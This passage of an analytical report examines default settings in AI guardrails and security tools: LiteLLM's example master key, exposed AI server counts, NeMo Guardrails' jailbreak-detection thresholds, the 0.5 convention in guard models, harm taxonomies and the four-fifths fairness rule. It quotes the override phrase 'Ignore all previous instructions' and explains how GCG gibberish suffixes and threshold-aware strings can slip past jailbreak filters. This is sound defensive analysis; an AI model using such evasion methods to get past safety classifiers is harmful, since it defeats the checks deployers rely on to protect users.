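Administrators can upgrade quickly when they have a reason, as they did with Cleo's file-transfer software. Before late October 2024, a median of 1.9% of the servers that reappeared in the scans upgraded each month. After a critical flaw was disclosed, the rate rose to 38.4%. A second fix and reports of attacks followed, and by January 63% had upgraded.

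Most of these administrators were evidently able to upgrade, so difficulty alone can't explain the earlier 1.9%. They acted after a public warning that their version was dangerous. I expect fewer such warnings about guardrail thresholds, because a poor threshold steadily lets through a few harmful answers at a time, and deployers don't all learn from a security bulletin on the same day that 0.5 is wrong for their product.

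Version numbers can also make administrators look more negligent than they are. Censys found 113,926 internet-facing servers running n8n, a program that links AI models to other applications. Censys could read the version on 89% of them, and 76% of those had at least one critical flaw. The median server was 103 releases behind, but those releases covered only about four months. An administrator who installed the latest version in March would have looked badly out of date by July.

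### The example key in LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway, software that a company puts between its applications and the AI providers it pays for. Like NeMo Guardrails, it handles requests before they reach a model, and administrators can add guardrails to it. One password, the master key, gives full control of the gateway. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026) explains that anyone with the master key can read every AI provider key the company has stored on the server and see the prompts and replies passing through.

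In February 2026, the security company Wiz tested 3,074 LiteLLM gateways that anyone could reach over the internet. It found that 294 of them (9.6%) accepted "sk-1234", the example key in LiteLLM's setup guide.

Of these 294 gateways, 191 had no key set, so the software would have accepted anything. The other 103, about 3.4% of all the gateways, still had the example key in place.

The 191 are the clearer case of a kept default. Before version 1.82.0-stable, a LiteLLM gateway without a master key gave every request full administrator rights. LiteLLM's developers had in effect chosen no protection for anyone who did not set a key.

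Whether "sk-1234" was a default depends on how the administrator installed the software. LiteLLM offered a ready-made file for Docker, a program that runs packaged software, with the master key already set to "sk-1234". A comment at the top described the credentials as placeholders for local evaluation that users should replace before any real use. It also included a command that downloads the file and starts the gateway in one step. Anyone who used that command could miss the key and the warning because they never had to open the file.

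By contrast, LiteLLM's *Gateway Quickstart* has readers create a settings file themselves, with "sk-1234" in the sample text, so they at least see the key. But an example in a guide can spread much as a default does, because copying it is the quickest way to get the next command to work. According to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026), Wiz described the key as shipping with both kinds of installation, without distinguishing between them.

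The maintainers seem to have chosen a fixed key for convenience, since it lets every newcomer follow the same instructions. The fixed key was still in the setup guide on 9 September 2026, seven months after the scan. In LiteLLM's current *Quickstart*, users run a command that generates a long random key, and the gateway will not start without one.

LiteLLM's security policy leaves administrators responsible for setup mistakes, such as failing to set a master key. It excludes attacks that depend on these mistakes, so the project does not treat them as vulnerabilities. This definition of a software flaw is defensible, but the project's installation design made the mistake easier to make.

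The scan can support opposite conclusions about how strongly defaults influence administrators. Nine in ten gateways had a key other than the example, which suggests that most professionals replace an obviously unsafe value. But many of those administrators may never have used the quick-start file, or may have installed LiteLLM with a tool that generated a key for them. To measure how often administrators keep the example key, Wiz would have needed to know how many gateways started with it. If only 200 of the 3,074 had, the 103 that kept it would be about half.

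The sample is also unusual. Wiz reports finding LiteLLM in roughly a third of cloud environments in its own data, so gateways open to the public internet are probably a small minority. Their administrators may be more careless than average, since they also left the gateway reachable, or they may have been running a quick test with nothing valuable on it.

A second scan, in August, found more than 85,000 instances, about 28 times as many as in February. Wiz thinks most of them were test systems or honeypots, which are decoys that researchers set up to attract and study attackers. Raw counts can therefore be very misleading, and nobody has a reliable current figure.

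### Counting exposed AI servers

The largest count comes from Censys, which, according to Hinton, found 164,088 servers with AI-related software open to the internet in October 2025 and 267,915 in July 2026, a rise of 63%. Sabin (2026) reports in *Companies are building with AI* that the count spans 44 products and includes more than 54,000 control panels for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people connect to their personal accounts.

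Censys notes that exposure doesn't prove a server is vulnerable or that anyone has broken into it. The number of exposed servers is even weaker evidence about defaults. If twice as many companies install a program and the same share expose it, that number doubles without any change in how administrators treat their settings.

A server can also be exposed for several reasons. The *Gateway Quickstart* shows LiteLLM starting at 0.0.0.0, so it accepts connections through any of the machine's network addresses. On a machine with a public address and no firewall, keeping that default exposes the gateway. Other programs accept connections only from the same machine until someone changes the setting, so if one of them is exposed, that is evidence that an administrator rejected the default.

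Some administrators expose a server on purpose, for example so that staff can reach it from home, and protect it with a login. Similarly, Hottell and colleagues point out that some owners of wireless routers deliberately left their networks open to share a connection, as many coffee shops did. Attributing exposure to defaults therefore requires checking what each product does when its user changes no settings, which a total for 44 products doesn't show.

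Censys suspects that permissive settings play a part. It says that AI coding assistants let developers put software online in an afternoon, often with such settings, and that many organisations may not know the tools are running. This is plausible, and it would make defaults more important, because there may be no administrator to review them. But the scans count servers and can't show how each one was set up.

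The same problem affects FTP, a decades-old way of transferring files. VPN Central's *Nearly 6 million internet-facing FTP servers remain exposed in 2026, Censys warns* (2026) describes a scan for FTP servers. Censys attributes much of the exposure to "default or inherited deployments" at hosting companies and on broadband networks. If a hosting company switches FTP on for every customer, thousands of servers could reflect one decision. Counting exposed servers doesn't distinguish these from servers whose owners still use FTP every day.

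Even the trend depends on how Censys counts. A preview of the same annual report, which Cybersecurity Dive covered, reported 183,000 internet addresses linked to AI services in October 2025 and more than 294,000 in early 2026. The final report's October figure was about 19,000 lower, and its July total was below the preview's early-2026 figure. The two versions may have counted different things, such as addresses in one and servers in the other. Combining the preview's early-2026 figure with the final report's July figure would show a decline instead of rapid growth.

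People who run scans also have to decide which machines are real. In August 2026, Censys (2026) rechecked its count of industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and utilities, and removed some that were probably not real.

*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports on a smaller scan, in which researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, the addresses at which software accepts requests. Only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, a login check built into web traffic. The other 98% may not all have been open to everyone, since an application can also check a password or key itself.

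Wiz, Censys and Mysterium VPN all sell security products, so they benefit when companies worry about exposed servers. This is a reason to read their methods closely, but not to dismiss their counts. Wiz and Censys also published qualifications that make their headlines less dramatic.

### Why thresholds are harder to trace

Inherited thresholds would also be harder to count in the same way. A router broadcasts whether it uses encryption, and an outsider can test whether a gateway accepts "sk-1234", but a guardrail gives no comparable signal. An outsider could send it many messages and note which it blocks, though the result would depend on the classifier, the harm categories and the threshold together.

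Hardly anyone would choose the key "sk-1234" independently, so finding it on a server is good evidence that someone copied it. A threshold of 0.5 provides little evidence of where it came from. The deployer may have kept the library's default, followed common research practice, or tested several values and found that 0.5 did best. Only the deployer's records or the people who set up the product could show which.

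Security experts also agree that a public server should not have a publicly known administrator key, whereas a threshold of 0.5 can be right for one product and wrong for another. Administrators can follow a simple instruction to replace an example key with a generated password, but replacing a threshold takes far more work. I therefore suspect that developers keep default thresholds far more often than administrators kept LiteLLM's example key, which 3.4% did.

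## Where do the default numbers in open-source AI guardrails come from?

Settings files rarely record where a threshold came from, and many makers publish only the number, but some explain how they chose it. NVIDIA explains the defaults for two checks in NeMo Guardrails, the library in front of the bank's chatbot. Both checks look for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training. *Jailbreak Protection*, a page in NVIDIA's documentation, gives each check's default, the data behind it and the resulting error rates.

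### How NeMo Guardrails scores a prompt

Both checks use perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a piece of text. The model goes through the text one word-fragment at a time and assigns a probability to the fragment that actually comes next. For N fragments with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N).

If the model gives every fragment a 1-in-20 chance, the perplexity is 20. The lowest possible value is 1, for text the model predicts perfectly, while random characters produce very high values. NeMo Guardrails calculates perplexity with GPT-2 large, which OpenAI released in 2019.

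The length-per-perplexity check divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and treats the prompt as a jailbreak if the result is above 89.79. Long, predictable text scores high. Many jailbreaks fit this description because people share role-play scripts that run for several paragraphs of ordinary English. A customer's long letter of complaint to a bank fits it too. If length is measured in characters, a 2,000-character letter with a perplexity of 20 scores 100 and is refused.

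The check never flags an English prompt of fewer than 90 characters, because perplexity is never below 1 and so the score can't be higher than the prompt's length. The customer's question about getting card details over the phone has 61 characters, and "Ignore all previous instructions" has 32.

### An average used as a threshold

To set the default, NVIDIA combined jailbreaks from several public datasets, including AdvBench, ToxicChat and JailbreakChat. It also used other prompts from the same datasets and 1,000 from Dolly-15k, a collection of everyday instructions.

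| Length divided by perplexity | Jailbreaks | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 25th percentile | 12.90 | 0.46 |
| Median | 47.32 | 2.40 |
| 75th percentile | 116.94 | 18.78 |
| Mean | 89.79 | 27.11 |
| Highest | 1,380.55 | 3,418.62 |

The default is the mean score of the jailbreaks. According to NVIDIA, it catches 31.19% of the jailbreaks in the collection and wrongly flags 7.44% of the other prompts.

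A mean isn't inherently a sensible threshold for separating two groups. Here, a few jailbreaks with very high scores pull the mean up to almost twice the median, so a threshold set there catches fewer than a third of the jailbreaks. NVIDIA explains that a higher threshold would catch fewer jailbreaks and produce fewer false positives, but it doesn't say why it chose the mean.

Other methods choose a threshold by its error rates. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), which evaluates guardrail classifiers on 100 harmful and 100 harmless records, uses two of them. One picks the threshold with the highest Youden index, the detection rate minus the false positive rate. NVIDIA's default, the mean, scores 31.19 − 7.44 = 23.75 points. The median, 47.32, would catch half the jailbreaks and flag at most a quarter of the other prompts, since three quarters of those score below 18.78. It would therefore score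 at least 25 points. NVIDIA's table shows that the median beats the mean by this standard, but it doesn't show which threshold is best.

Choosing a threshold with the Youden index also involves a value judgment, because the index gives equal weight to the share of jailbreaks missed and the share of harmless prompts blocked. If 1% of prompts are jailbreaks, this treats a missed jailbreak as 99 times as bad as a wrongly blocked prompt.

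The other method in *Beyond Red-Teaming* sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful item, so that the tool misses none of them. On NVIDIA's data, this would give a threshold of 0.03, which would block more than three quarters of the harmless prompts. This happens because the score does a poor job of separating harmless prompts from jailbreaks. The highest-scoring harmless prompt is well above the highest-scoring jailbreak.

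The published error rates are also somewhat uncertain. When NVIDIA inspected the false positives by hand, it found some mislabelled examples and many "system-like prompts", which resemble the standing instructions developers write for a model. It concluded that the check should generally be safe for applications that answer simple questions. In *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, NVIDIA researchers Galinkin and Sablotny (2024) similarly thought that ToxicChat, one of the source datasets, contained slightly fewer real jailbreaks than the 226 labelled.

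NVIDIA intends both checks for English only and warns of significantly more false positives on other text, including code. The reason is fairly clear for the check that looks for high perplexity, described below, because GPT-2 learned mostly from English and assigns higher perplexity to other languages. In the length-per-perplexity check, though, higher perplexity lowers the score. Long, repetitive code could still score high, but NVIDIA doesn't explain why this check would produce more false positives on non-English text. A bank with many Spanish-speaking customers therefore can't rely on the 7.44%.

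### What the default does to 100,000 prompts

Suppose the bank's chatbot receives 100,000 prompts, 1% of them are jailbreaks, and NVIDIA's error rates hold for this traffic. Of the 1,000 jailbreaks, the check catches about 312 and misses 688. Of the 99,000 harmless prompts, it flags about 7,366. So only about one in 25 flagged prompts is a real jailbreak.

Without the check, the bank would suffer all 1,000 misses. With it, the bank avoids 312 of them but pays for 7,366 wrong blocks. Using C_FN for the cost of a miss and C_FP for the cost of a wrong block, as before, the check is better than nothing when

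312 × C_FN > 7,366 × C_FP,

or when a miss costs more than about 24 times as much as a wrong block. The result depends heavily on how common jailbreaks are.

| Jailbreaks as a share of 100,000 prompts | Caught | Missed | Harmless prompts flagged | A miss must cost at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 31 | 69 | 7,433 | 238 wrong blocks |
| 1% | 312 | 688 | 7,366 | 24 wrong blocks |
| 10% | 3,119 | 6,881 | 6,696 | 2 wrong blocks |

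These figures overstate the check's benefit, because they assume that every jailbreak it catches would otherwise have succeeded. If the main model would have refused half of them anyway, the required ratio at 1% doubles to about 47. A deployer whose product could help someone build a weapon might accept that ratio, but 7% of customers is a lot to turn away for a bank that mostly answers questions about opening hours and lost cards.

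A deployer could also send flagged prompts to a slower, more accurate check instead of blocking them, so that a false positive causes only a short delay. The break-even ratio would be the same, but C_FP would be far smaller.

### How the number reaches a settings file

Installing NeMo Guardrails does not by itself apply the 89.79 default, because a developer has to switch the check on. NVIDIA then asks developers to configure "the desired thresholds" and gives a sample settings file containing 89.79 and 1845.65, the default for the other check. NVIDIA's *Using Jailbreak Detection Heuristics*, an older tutorial, has readers add the same two lines, and a newer version, NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics*, still includes them. The numbers are also in the code, and NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.library.jailbreak_detection.server*, a reference page, lists them as the values the server uses when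 a request specifies none.

Anyone who later reviews a settings file copied from the tutorial would have to recognise 89.79 to know that it came from NVIDIA.

The software accepts any threshold above zero, so it does little to catch a bad choice. A developer used to other guardrails who typed 0.5 would get no error message, but the check would flag between half and three quarters of the harmless prompts in NVIDIA's collection.

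Both checks also fail open. If the server that computes the scores is unreachable, times out or returns an error, NeMo Guardrails logs the failure and lets the prompt through without notifying the application. NVIDIA recommends monitoring the server and adding checks that don't depend on an outside service. This advice matters more here than for most checks, because an outage would end thousands of needless refusals along with a few hundred correct ones, and customers would probably think the chatbot had improved.

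Timeouts are a realistic concern. The older tutorial presents the check as a fast, cheap alternative to asking a language model about each prompt. In NVIDIA's timings, the check took 115 milliseconds on average with a graphics processor, but about two seconds with an ordinary processor.

### A better number for a narrower attack

The other check computes the perplexity of the beginning and the end of a prompt separately, and flags the prompt if either is above 1845.65. It examines only prompts of more than 20 words. It targets attacks such as GCG, in which a program searches for a string of apparent gibberish that makes a model comply with a request when added to it. The example in NVIDIA's tutorial is a request to plan a theft from a charity, followed by a jumble of brackets and word fragments.

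NVIDIA generated 50 GCG prompts and used the second-lowest perplexity among them as the default threshold. It reports that this threshold catches 49 of the 50 and wrongly flags 0.04% of the harmless prompts. At that rate, it would wrongly block about 40 of 99,000 harmless prompts, compared with 7,366 for the length-per-perplexity check.

This default has a much clearer rationale, which is to catch nearly every known example of the attack. It works because gibberish and English prose have very different perplexities. But detecting 49 out of 50 attacks is weaker evidence than it sounds, because NVIDIA chose the threshold using the same 50 prompts. Even one miss in 50 new prompts would be consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 89% to almost 100%.

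The benefit also depends on how many attackers use gibberish. If all 1,000 jailbreaks in the bank's traffic used it, the check would catch about 980. If only ten did, it would catch about ten and still block 40 harmless prompts, so it would be worth using only if a miss did at least four times as much harm as a wrong block. Attackers can also read the default in the documentation and search for a string that stays below 1845.65. Galinkin and Sablotny cite earlier research in which every defence examined failed against attacks redesigned to get around it.

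NeMo Guardrails also offers a trained jailbreak detector with the same design as Galinkin and Sablotny's. Their detector caught 78% of jailbreaks in their own test set and wrongly flagged 0.9% of other prompts. It caught only 19% of jailbreaks in ToxicChat but 96% in JailbreakHub, a collection of prompts from Reddit, Discord and similar sites. A deployer who knew only one of these results could badly misjudge how well the detector would work.

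### Why so many tools use 0.5

LLM Guard, an open-source library from the security company Protect AI, has 15 scanners for prompts and 20 for model outputs, according to AppSec Santa's *LLM Guard*. Protect AI's *Toxicity Scanner* gives 0.5 as the default score above which text counts as toxic. Its *Prompt Injection Scanner*, which covers attempts to take control of a model with planted instructions, shows 0.5 only in sample code and doesn't call it the default. Neither page gives a reason for the number.

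Maintainers probably choose 0.5 because a classifier with two labels switches from one to the other at that value, so they can ship it without collecting any data. By contrast, NVIDIA's default of 89.79 at least reflects something the company measured.

It also means the number can stay the same while its effect changes. Protect AI's *Changelog* shows that the prompt-injection scanner used four different classifiers between September 2023 and April 2024, but lists no new threshold with any of them. The maintainers did record raising the threshold for another scanner, which detects gibberish, to reduce false positives.

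The first of those four classifiers was added because it produced fewer false positives than its predecessor. Galinkin and Sablotny later tested it on jailbreaks with a threshold of 0.9, which requires a much higher score to flag a prompt than 0.5 does. It still wrongly flagged 39% of the non-jailbreak prompts in ToxicChat, 67% in their own test set and 96% in JailbreakHub. The test was not generous, because the classifier had been trained to find injections and they were comparing it with their own detector. But at a threshold of 0.5, it would have wrongly flagged at least as many of these prompts.

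The convention is still in use. Red Hat Developer's *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026) shows readers how to run Protect AI's newer classifier inside NeMo Guardrails, and sets the threshold at 0.5 without commenting on the choice. The tutorial reports correct results on 12 of 13 test prompts. This is a reasonable demonstration that the software works, but it provides almost no evidence about whether 0.5 is a good threshold.

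### What the model makers recommended

Tasawong and colleagues cite the Llama Guard and ShieldGemma papers for the 0.5 convention, but neither paper relies on it for its main results. In *Llama Guard*, Meta's researchers used a measure that covers every threshold, and noted that the curve behind it helps in choosing a threshold for a particular use. When they compared Llama Guard with a Microsoft service that rates severity from 0 to 6, they tried each cut-off from 1 to 6 and kept the one that gave Microsoft's service the best result.

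*ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported F1 at whichever threshold gave the highest value. F1 at 0.5 can only be equal or lower, so a deployer who runs the model at 0.5 may get worse results than the published score suggests. Google's team also criticised guards that output only a verdict, since they leave users nothing to adjust, and advised deployers to set thresholds for their own use.

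Researchers who compare many guardrails have less freedom to choose their own thresholds. *GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrails using each one's own verdict, partly because several commercial services don't provide scores. This is fair to the tools as shipped, but it also means that published rankings partly reflect each maker's default threshold.

### What happened when researchers moved the threshold

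The clearest test of 0.5 on guard models comes from SEA-SafeguardBench, the Southeast Asian benchmark by Tasawong and colleagues. It contains 21,640 prompts and responses in English and seven other languages, and has three parts:

- For general topics, the team took 600 prompts with their responses from three English benchmarks, machine-translated them, and had fluent speakers correct the results.
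- For local topics, native speakers wrote matching safe and harmful prompts about 1,338 subjects, such as festivals, laws and public figures.
- For content generation, the team listed things people should not do in each country, asked a model to write material encouraging them, and had four annotators judge each prompt and response.

In a comparison of three models, F1 peaked at a threshold near 0.1 for ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B. The third, Gemma 3 27B, was a general-purpose model instructed to act as a guard. Its results hardly changed with the threshold, and it tended to flag too much at any setting.

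In a separate analysis, Llama Guard 3 labelled both the prompt and the response safe in 25% of the pairs where both were harmful. A lower threshold would reduce such errors. Google's team, by contrast, had warned that ShieldGemma might be overly conservative, which would be a reason to raise its threshold. Both assessments could be accurate for the data they were based on.

A deployer shouldn't copy 0.1 either, because the threshold that gives the best F1 depends on how common harmful messages are. Half the prompts about local topics are harmful, as are 58% of those on general topics. A hypothetical guard might catch 70% of harmful messages and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones at a threshold of 0.5, but catch 85% and wrongly flag 8% at 0.1. If half the messages are harmful, moving to 0.1 raises F1 from 0.81 to 0.88. If only 1% are harmful, the same move lowers F1 from 0.38 to 0.17, because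 the additional false positives far outnumber the additional harmful messages caught.

The drop in scores outside English varied between models. On general prompts, Llama Guard 3 8B scored 93.9 out of 100 in English and 90.4 in the Southeast Asian languages, while the newer Llama Guard 4 fell from 92.6 to 84.6. Content-generation prompts were harder, and Llama Guard 3 scored 56.7 on them even in English. Better translation would not have fixed that, because the model didn't know the local norms on which the labels depended. Those prompts also included fewer clearly harmful ones, which by itself lowers the score.

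### Why 0.7 in one tool is not stricter or looser than 0.5 in another

Other tools use different defaults for similar checks. Mend's *Prompt Injection* gives a default of 0.6. Coralogix's *Guardrails prebuilt policies* gives 0.7 for prompt injection, personal data and toxic language, although leaking a card number and letting an insult through are very different mistakes. Guardrails AI's *Prompt Injection Detector* (2025) gives 0.8 for a prompt-injection check in the Guardrails AI library, and Cloud APIM's *Prompt injection* sets the threshold at 90 out of 100. None of these pages shows how its number was derived.

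The list doesn't rank the tools from cautious to permissive, because their scores measure different things. Mend's score is a probability from a small classifier that runs on the user's machine. Cloud APIM and the Guardrails AI check have a second language model rate the prompt by writing a number, and such a model may favour round figures. One attack among Cloud APIM's examples has an expected score of exactly 90. It is unclear whether that attack would get through, because the company describes the rule once as blocking scores above the threshold and once as blocking scores at or above it.

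Cloudflare's *Prompt injection* describes a score from 1 to 99 on which low values indicate an attack. A developer who reused another tool's rule to block everything above 50 would block normal messages and let attacks through.

Even two scores that both look like probabilities can differ for purely technical reasons. ShieldGemma's formula has a setting called temperature, T, which makes the scores more or less extreme. With the formula's other adjustment switched off, a score p at T = 1 becomes

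p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)).

At T = 2, a message that scored 0.9 scores 0.75, so a threshold of 0.8 that would have blocked it now lets it through, even though the model still ranks all messages in the same order. Only a score of 0.5 stays the same, which is one advantage of the convention of setting the threshold there.

Changing the threshold barely affects some guards. Na examined a guard that reasons in text before giving its verdict and found that 99.8% of its scores were zero or one, so moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would change almost nothing. When Na allowed the guard to flag only 1% of harmless items, its detection rate fell to about a tenth of what it had been.

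A classifier's score can also mean different things on different kinds of text. Liu and colleagues found that the gap between WildGuard's confidence and its accuracy was 4.4 points on one set of prompts and 33.8 on another. *UniGuard* (2026) shows the practical effect on a guard that decides only when it is confident and passes other cases to a person or a stronger model. The researchers set the confidence threshold so that the guard would decide at least 80% of cases in their development data. Without their calibration method, it decided only 34% to 42% of cases in three unfamiliar benchmarks. A company with enough reviewers for a fifth of its traffic would have had to review about three times that amount.

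Mend's tool ships with enforcement turned off, so a detection doesn't block anything unless the developer changes that setting. This default matters more than the 0.6 threshold, which would make Mend look stricter than Coralogix in a list of thresholds. Starting with enforcement off may be sensible, since a team can watch the detections before it blocks anyone.

### The list of harms is a default too

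Meta's researchers chose six categories of harm for the first Llama Guard to detect: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. In *Llama Guard*, they called this list a "sample taxonomy" and wrote that "there is no one standard." Deployers who ran the model with its original instructions adopted that sample as their policy.

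The definitions contain choices that a deployer might not notice. Under the original guidelines, if a user expresses an intent to harm themselves, any response without links to health resources is inappropriate, "even if entirely supportive". That rule is defensible for a shopping assistant, but a counselling service might want its chatbot to continue the conversation.

The amount of data also varied widely between categories. Meta's specialists labelled 13,997 prompts and their responses, and used three quarters of them for training. Criminal planning accounted for 3,915 of the prompts and self-harm for 89, but the same threshold applied to both.

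Llama Guard 3 replaced the six categories with the 14 on the MLCommons list, adding defamation, privacy, intellectual property, elections and specialised advice, among others. Tasawong and colleagues referred annotators to this list for judging the generated content. For prompts written by native speakers, they used an edited version that added local taboos and misinformation and left out the abuse of code interpreters. The list defines specialised advice as financial, medical or legal advice, or a claim that something dangerous is safe. But a bank's chatbot may be built to give financial advice, and a guard that applied the category literally could block a useful answer about mortgages. The developer might try to fix this by raising the threshold, which would weaken the filter for every other category too.

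Google's ShieldGemma has its own six categories: sexually explicit material, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, violence, and obscenity. The customer's question about obtaining card details by phone falls under non-violent crimes in the MLCommons list, which include fraud and scams. It has no obvious place in ShieldGemma's list, where the examples of dangerous content are weapons, terrorism, and suicide. The bank could therefore get opposite verdicts from the two guards even with both thresholds at 0.5.

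A longer list of categories can also make the same threshold stricter. Zeng and colleagues scored each message separately for every category and used the highest score as the overall result, so adding a category can raise a message's score but never lower it. If each category wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, independently of the others, six categories would flag 5.9% and 14 would flag 13.1%. Real categories overlap, so the increase would be smaller, but a deployer who switches on more categories without checking the threshold should expect more false positives.

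Developers can change the list in Llama Guard by editing its instructions, without retraining the model. *Llama Guard* tests this on a dataset that OpenAI had labelled according to its own policy. The model scored 0.837 with its default categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's, and 0.872 when the instructions also included descriptions and a few examples. These gains were modest, probably because Meta's and OpenAI's ideas of harm were already similar.

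The guardrails' defaults are less similar to the rules that regulated industries follow. Kang and colleagues collected more than 150 policy documents from eight fields, derived over 1,000 rules from them, and used language models to write examples that broke or followed each rule. Llama Guard 4 caught 75.9% of the violations in cybersecurity, but only 3.8% of those based on the EU's AI Act and 3.4% of those based on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The older Llama Guard 2 caught 53.4% of the AI Act violations and 60.2% of the GDPR violations, so a deployer who upgraded would have lost most of that coverage.

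The low figures are not evidence of a defect, because the examples are synthetic and Meta never presented Llama Guard as a check on legal compliance. But the choice of guard can greatly affect the results before anyone sets a threshold. On the finance rules, which are closest to the bank's business, ShieldGemma 9B caught 1% of violations, Llama Guard 4 caught 60.6%, and IBM's Granite Guardian 3B caught 86%.

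## How does one tool's number become an industry norm?

Fairness toolkits contain a number that people have been copying since the 1970s, so it can show how a number spreads over decades, while guardrail thresholds are too new to do so. The four-fifths rule, or 80% rule, compares the rates at which an employer selects people from different groups. If an employer hires 50% of the men who apply and 38% of the women, the ratio is 38/50, or 0.76. The hiring process fails because that is below 0.8.

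### A compromise between 70% and 90%

The four-fifths rule comes from American law on disparate impact, which is the unintended harm an apparently neutral practice, such as a written test, does to a protected group. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace the rule to guidance that California's employment regulator issued in 1972. They found no official explanation of the number. According to one account, some drafters wanted 70% and others 90%, so they compromised on 80%. The drafters also wanted a proper statistical test, but the staff who had to enforce the guidance couldn't run one.

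Four federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978, in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. One of them, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), faced up to 80,000 investigations a year and needed a way to decide which to pursue. The agencies called the rule a "rule of thumb" that was "not intended as a legal definition". A smaller gap could still count as evidence if it was statistically and practically significant, and a larger one might not count if few people had applied.

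A rough number does limited damage when it only decides which cases to investigate, since investigators can still clear an employer who was wrongly flagged. But from the start, employers had a reason to treat 80% as a pass mark. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, explain that an employer whose test had no adverse impact could avoid the complex and expensive work of proving that the test predicted job performance.

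### From rule of thumb to formula

In 2015, Feldman and colleagues gave computer scientists a version of the rule that they could calculate from any dataset. It divides people into a majority group and everyone else. The dataset has "disparate impact" if

(share of the others with a good outcome) / (share of the majority with a good outcome) ≤ 0.8.

Feldman and colleagues wrote that they used the four-fifths value for "notational convenience only", but the number spread further than this caveat did.

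Watkins and Chen describe what changed between the guidelines and the formula. A ratio that agencies had weighed as evidence became the definition of disparate impact, and a rule about employment became a rule about any decision with a good and a bad outcome. Under the guidelines, agencies compared each race, sex or ethnic group with the group with the highest rate, whereas the formula uses the majority as the comparison group.

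This last change can reverse a result. Suppose an employer hires 40% of applicants from the majority, 60% from one minority and 35% from another, and the two minorities are the same size. Under the guidelines, the second minority's rate is 35/60, or 0.58 of the highest, which fails. The formula combines the two minorities into one group, which hides the second minority's low rate. The combined rate is 47.5%, or 1.19 times the majority's, which passes.

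### Seven toolkits, six with the same number

Watkins and Chen surveyed seven fairness toolkits in February 2022, four of them open source.

| Open-source toolkit | Downloads | Where its documentation suggested 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn (Microsoft) | 391,898 | Nowhere |
| AI Fairness 360 (IBM) | 178,736 | An online demonstration and a tutorial on medical spending |
| Aequitas | 83,750 | The pass mark in its sample audit report |
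| audit-AI (pymetrics) | 21,159 | The project's introductory page |

The three commercial products, from Salesforce, Fairplay AI and H2O.ai, also used 80%. Fairplay AI's product checks mortgages, although American fair-lending regulations don't mention the four-fifths rule when they address disparate impact. On audit-AI's page, pymetrics wrongly called 80% "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC" and applied it to decisions outside employment without a warning.

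Aequitas extended the 0.8 threshold furthest. Its documentation treated any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair (1.25 is 1/0.8, so the result is the same whichever group is the denominator), and it applied this range to other measures, including false positive rates. If a model wrongly flags 1% of one group and 1.3% of another, the ratio is 1.3 and the model fails the audit over a difference of 0.3 percentage points. A model that wrongly flags 40% and 49% passes with a ratio of 1.23, even though the difference is 9 percentage points.

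Watkins and Chen note that the toolkits had at least 600,000 downloads in total, and see a risk of unfounded legal claims on a large scale. But Fairlearn, which recommends no threshold, accounts for 58% of the downloads. The other three had about 284,000, and a download doesn't show that anyone applied the rule.

Leaving a suggested threshold out of Fairlearn did not always help. Watkins and Chen found a data scientist who looked for one there, found none, then checked AI Fairness 360 and used 80%. This is a single case, but it resembles a norm more than anything in the evidence on guardrails does. The 80% was not preset for this user, who looked for a number because a fairness check seemed to need one.

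The survey covers documentation, so it can't show how many companies adopted 80%, and 0.8 wasn't strictly a default in every toolkit. But it shows that makers with no common owner recommended the same number, which is one requirement of a de facto standard. Watkins and Chen also acknowledge that they can't easily establish whether the 2015 formula caused the toolkits' choices. Some makers probably took the number directly from employment law, as pymetrics seems to have done.

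### Hired or turned down

The ratio also depends on which outcome a developer counts. In the opening example, the employer hired 50% of men and 38% of women, so it rejected 50% of men and 62% of women. The ratio of the rejection rates is 62/50, or 1.24, which is inside Aequitas's range. The same decisions therefore pass when the developer compares rejection rates, even though they fail when the developer compares hiring rates.

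Raghavan and Kim give two more pairs of hiring rates to show that the rule is harder on selective employers. Adding the rejection rates reverses the verdict on both pairs.

| Hiring rates | Ratio | Result | Rejection rates | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 38% | 0.76 | Fail | 50% and 62% | 1.24 | Pass |
| 2% and 1.5% | 0.75 | Fail | 98% and 98.5% | 1.01 | Pass |
| 90% and 73% | 0.81 | Pass | 10% and 27% | 2.70 | Fail |

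Only the second row fails on hiring rates, although its gap is half a percentage point and the third row's is 17 points. A ratio magnifies differences between small numbers, so the rarer outcome usually looks less fair.

The employment guidelines specify selection rates, but a developer who borrows the rule for another purpose has no guidance on which rate to compare. Suppose the bank's guardrail blocks 2% of harmless messages in standard English and 3% in a regional dialect. The ratio of the block rates is 1.5, which clearly fails the rule, but the ratio of the pass rates is 97/98, or 0.99, which is nearly perfect.

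### A weak test and a worse target

The four-fifths rule ignores sample size. Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, for a ratio of 0.67. The first firm has 100 applicants of each sex, and the second has ten of each. If the second firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would still have failed the test, but for disadvantaging men.

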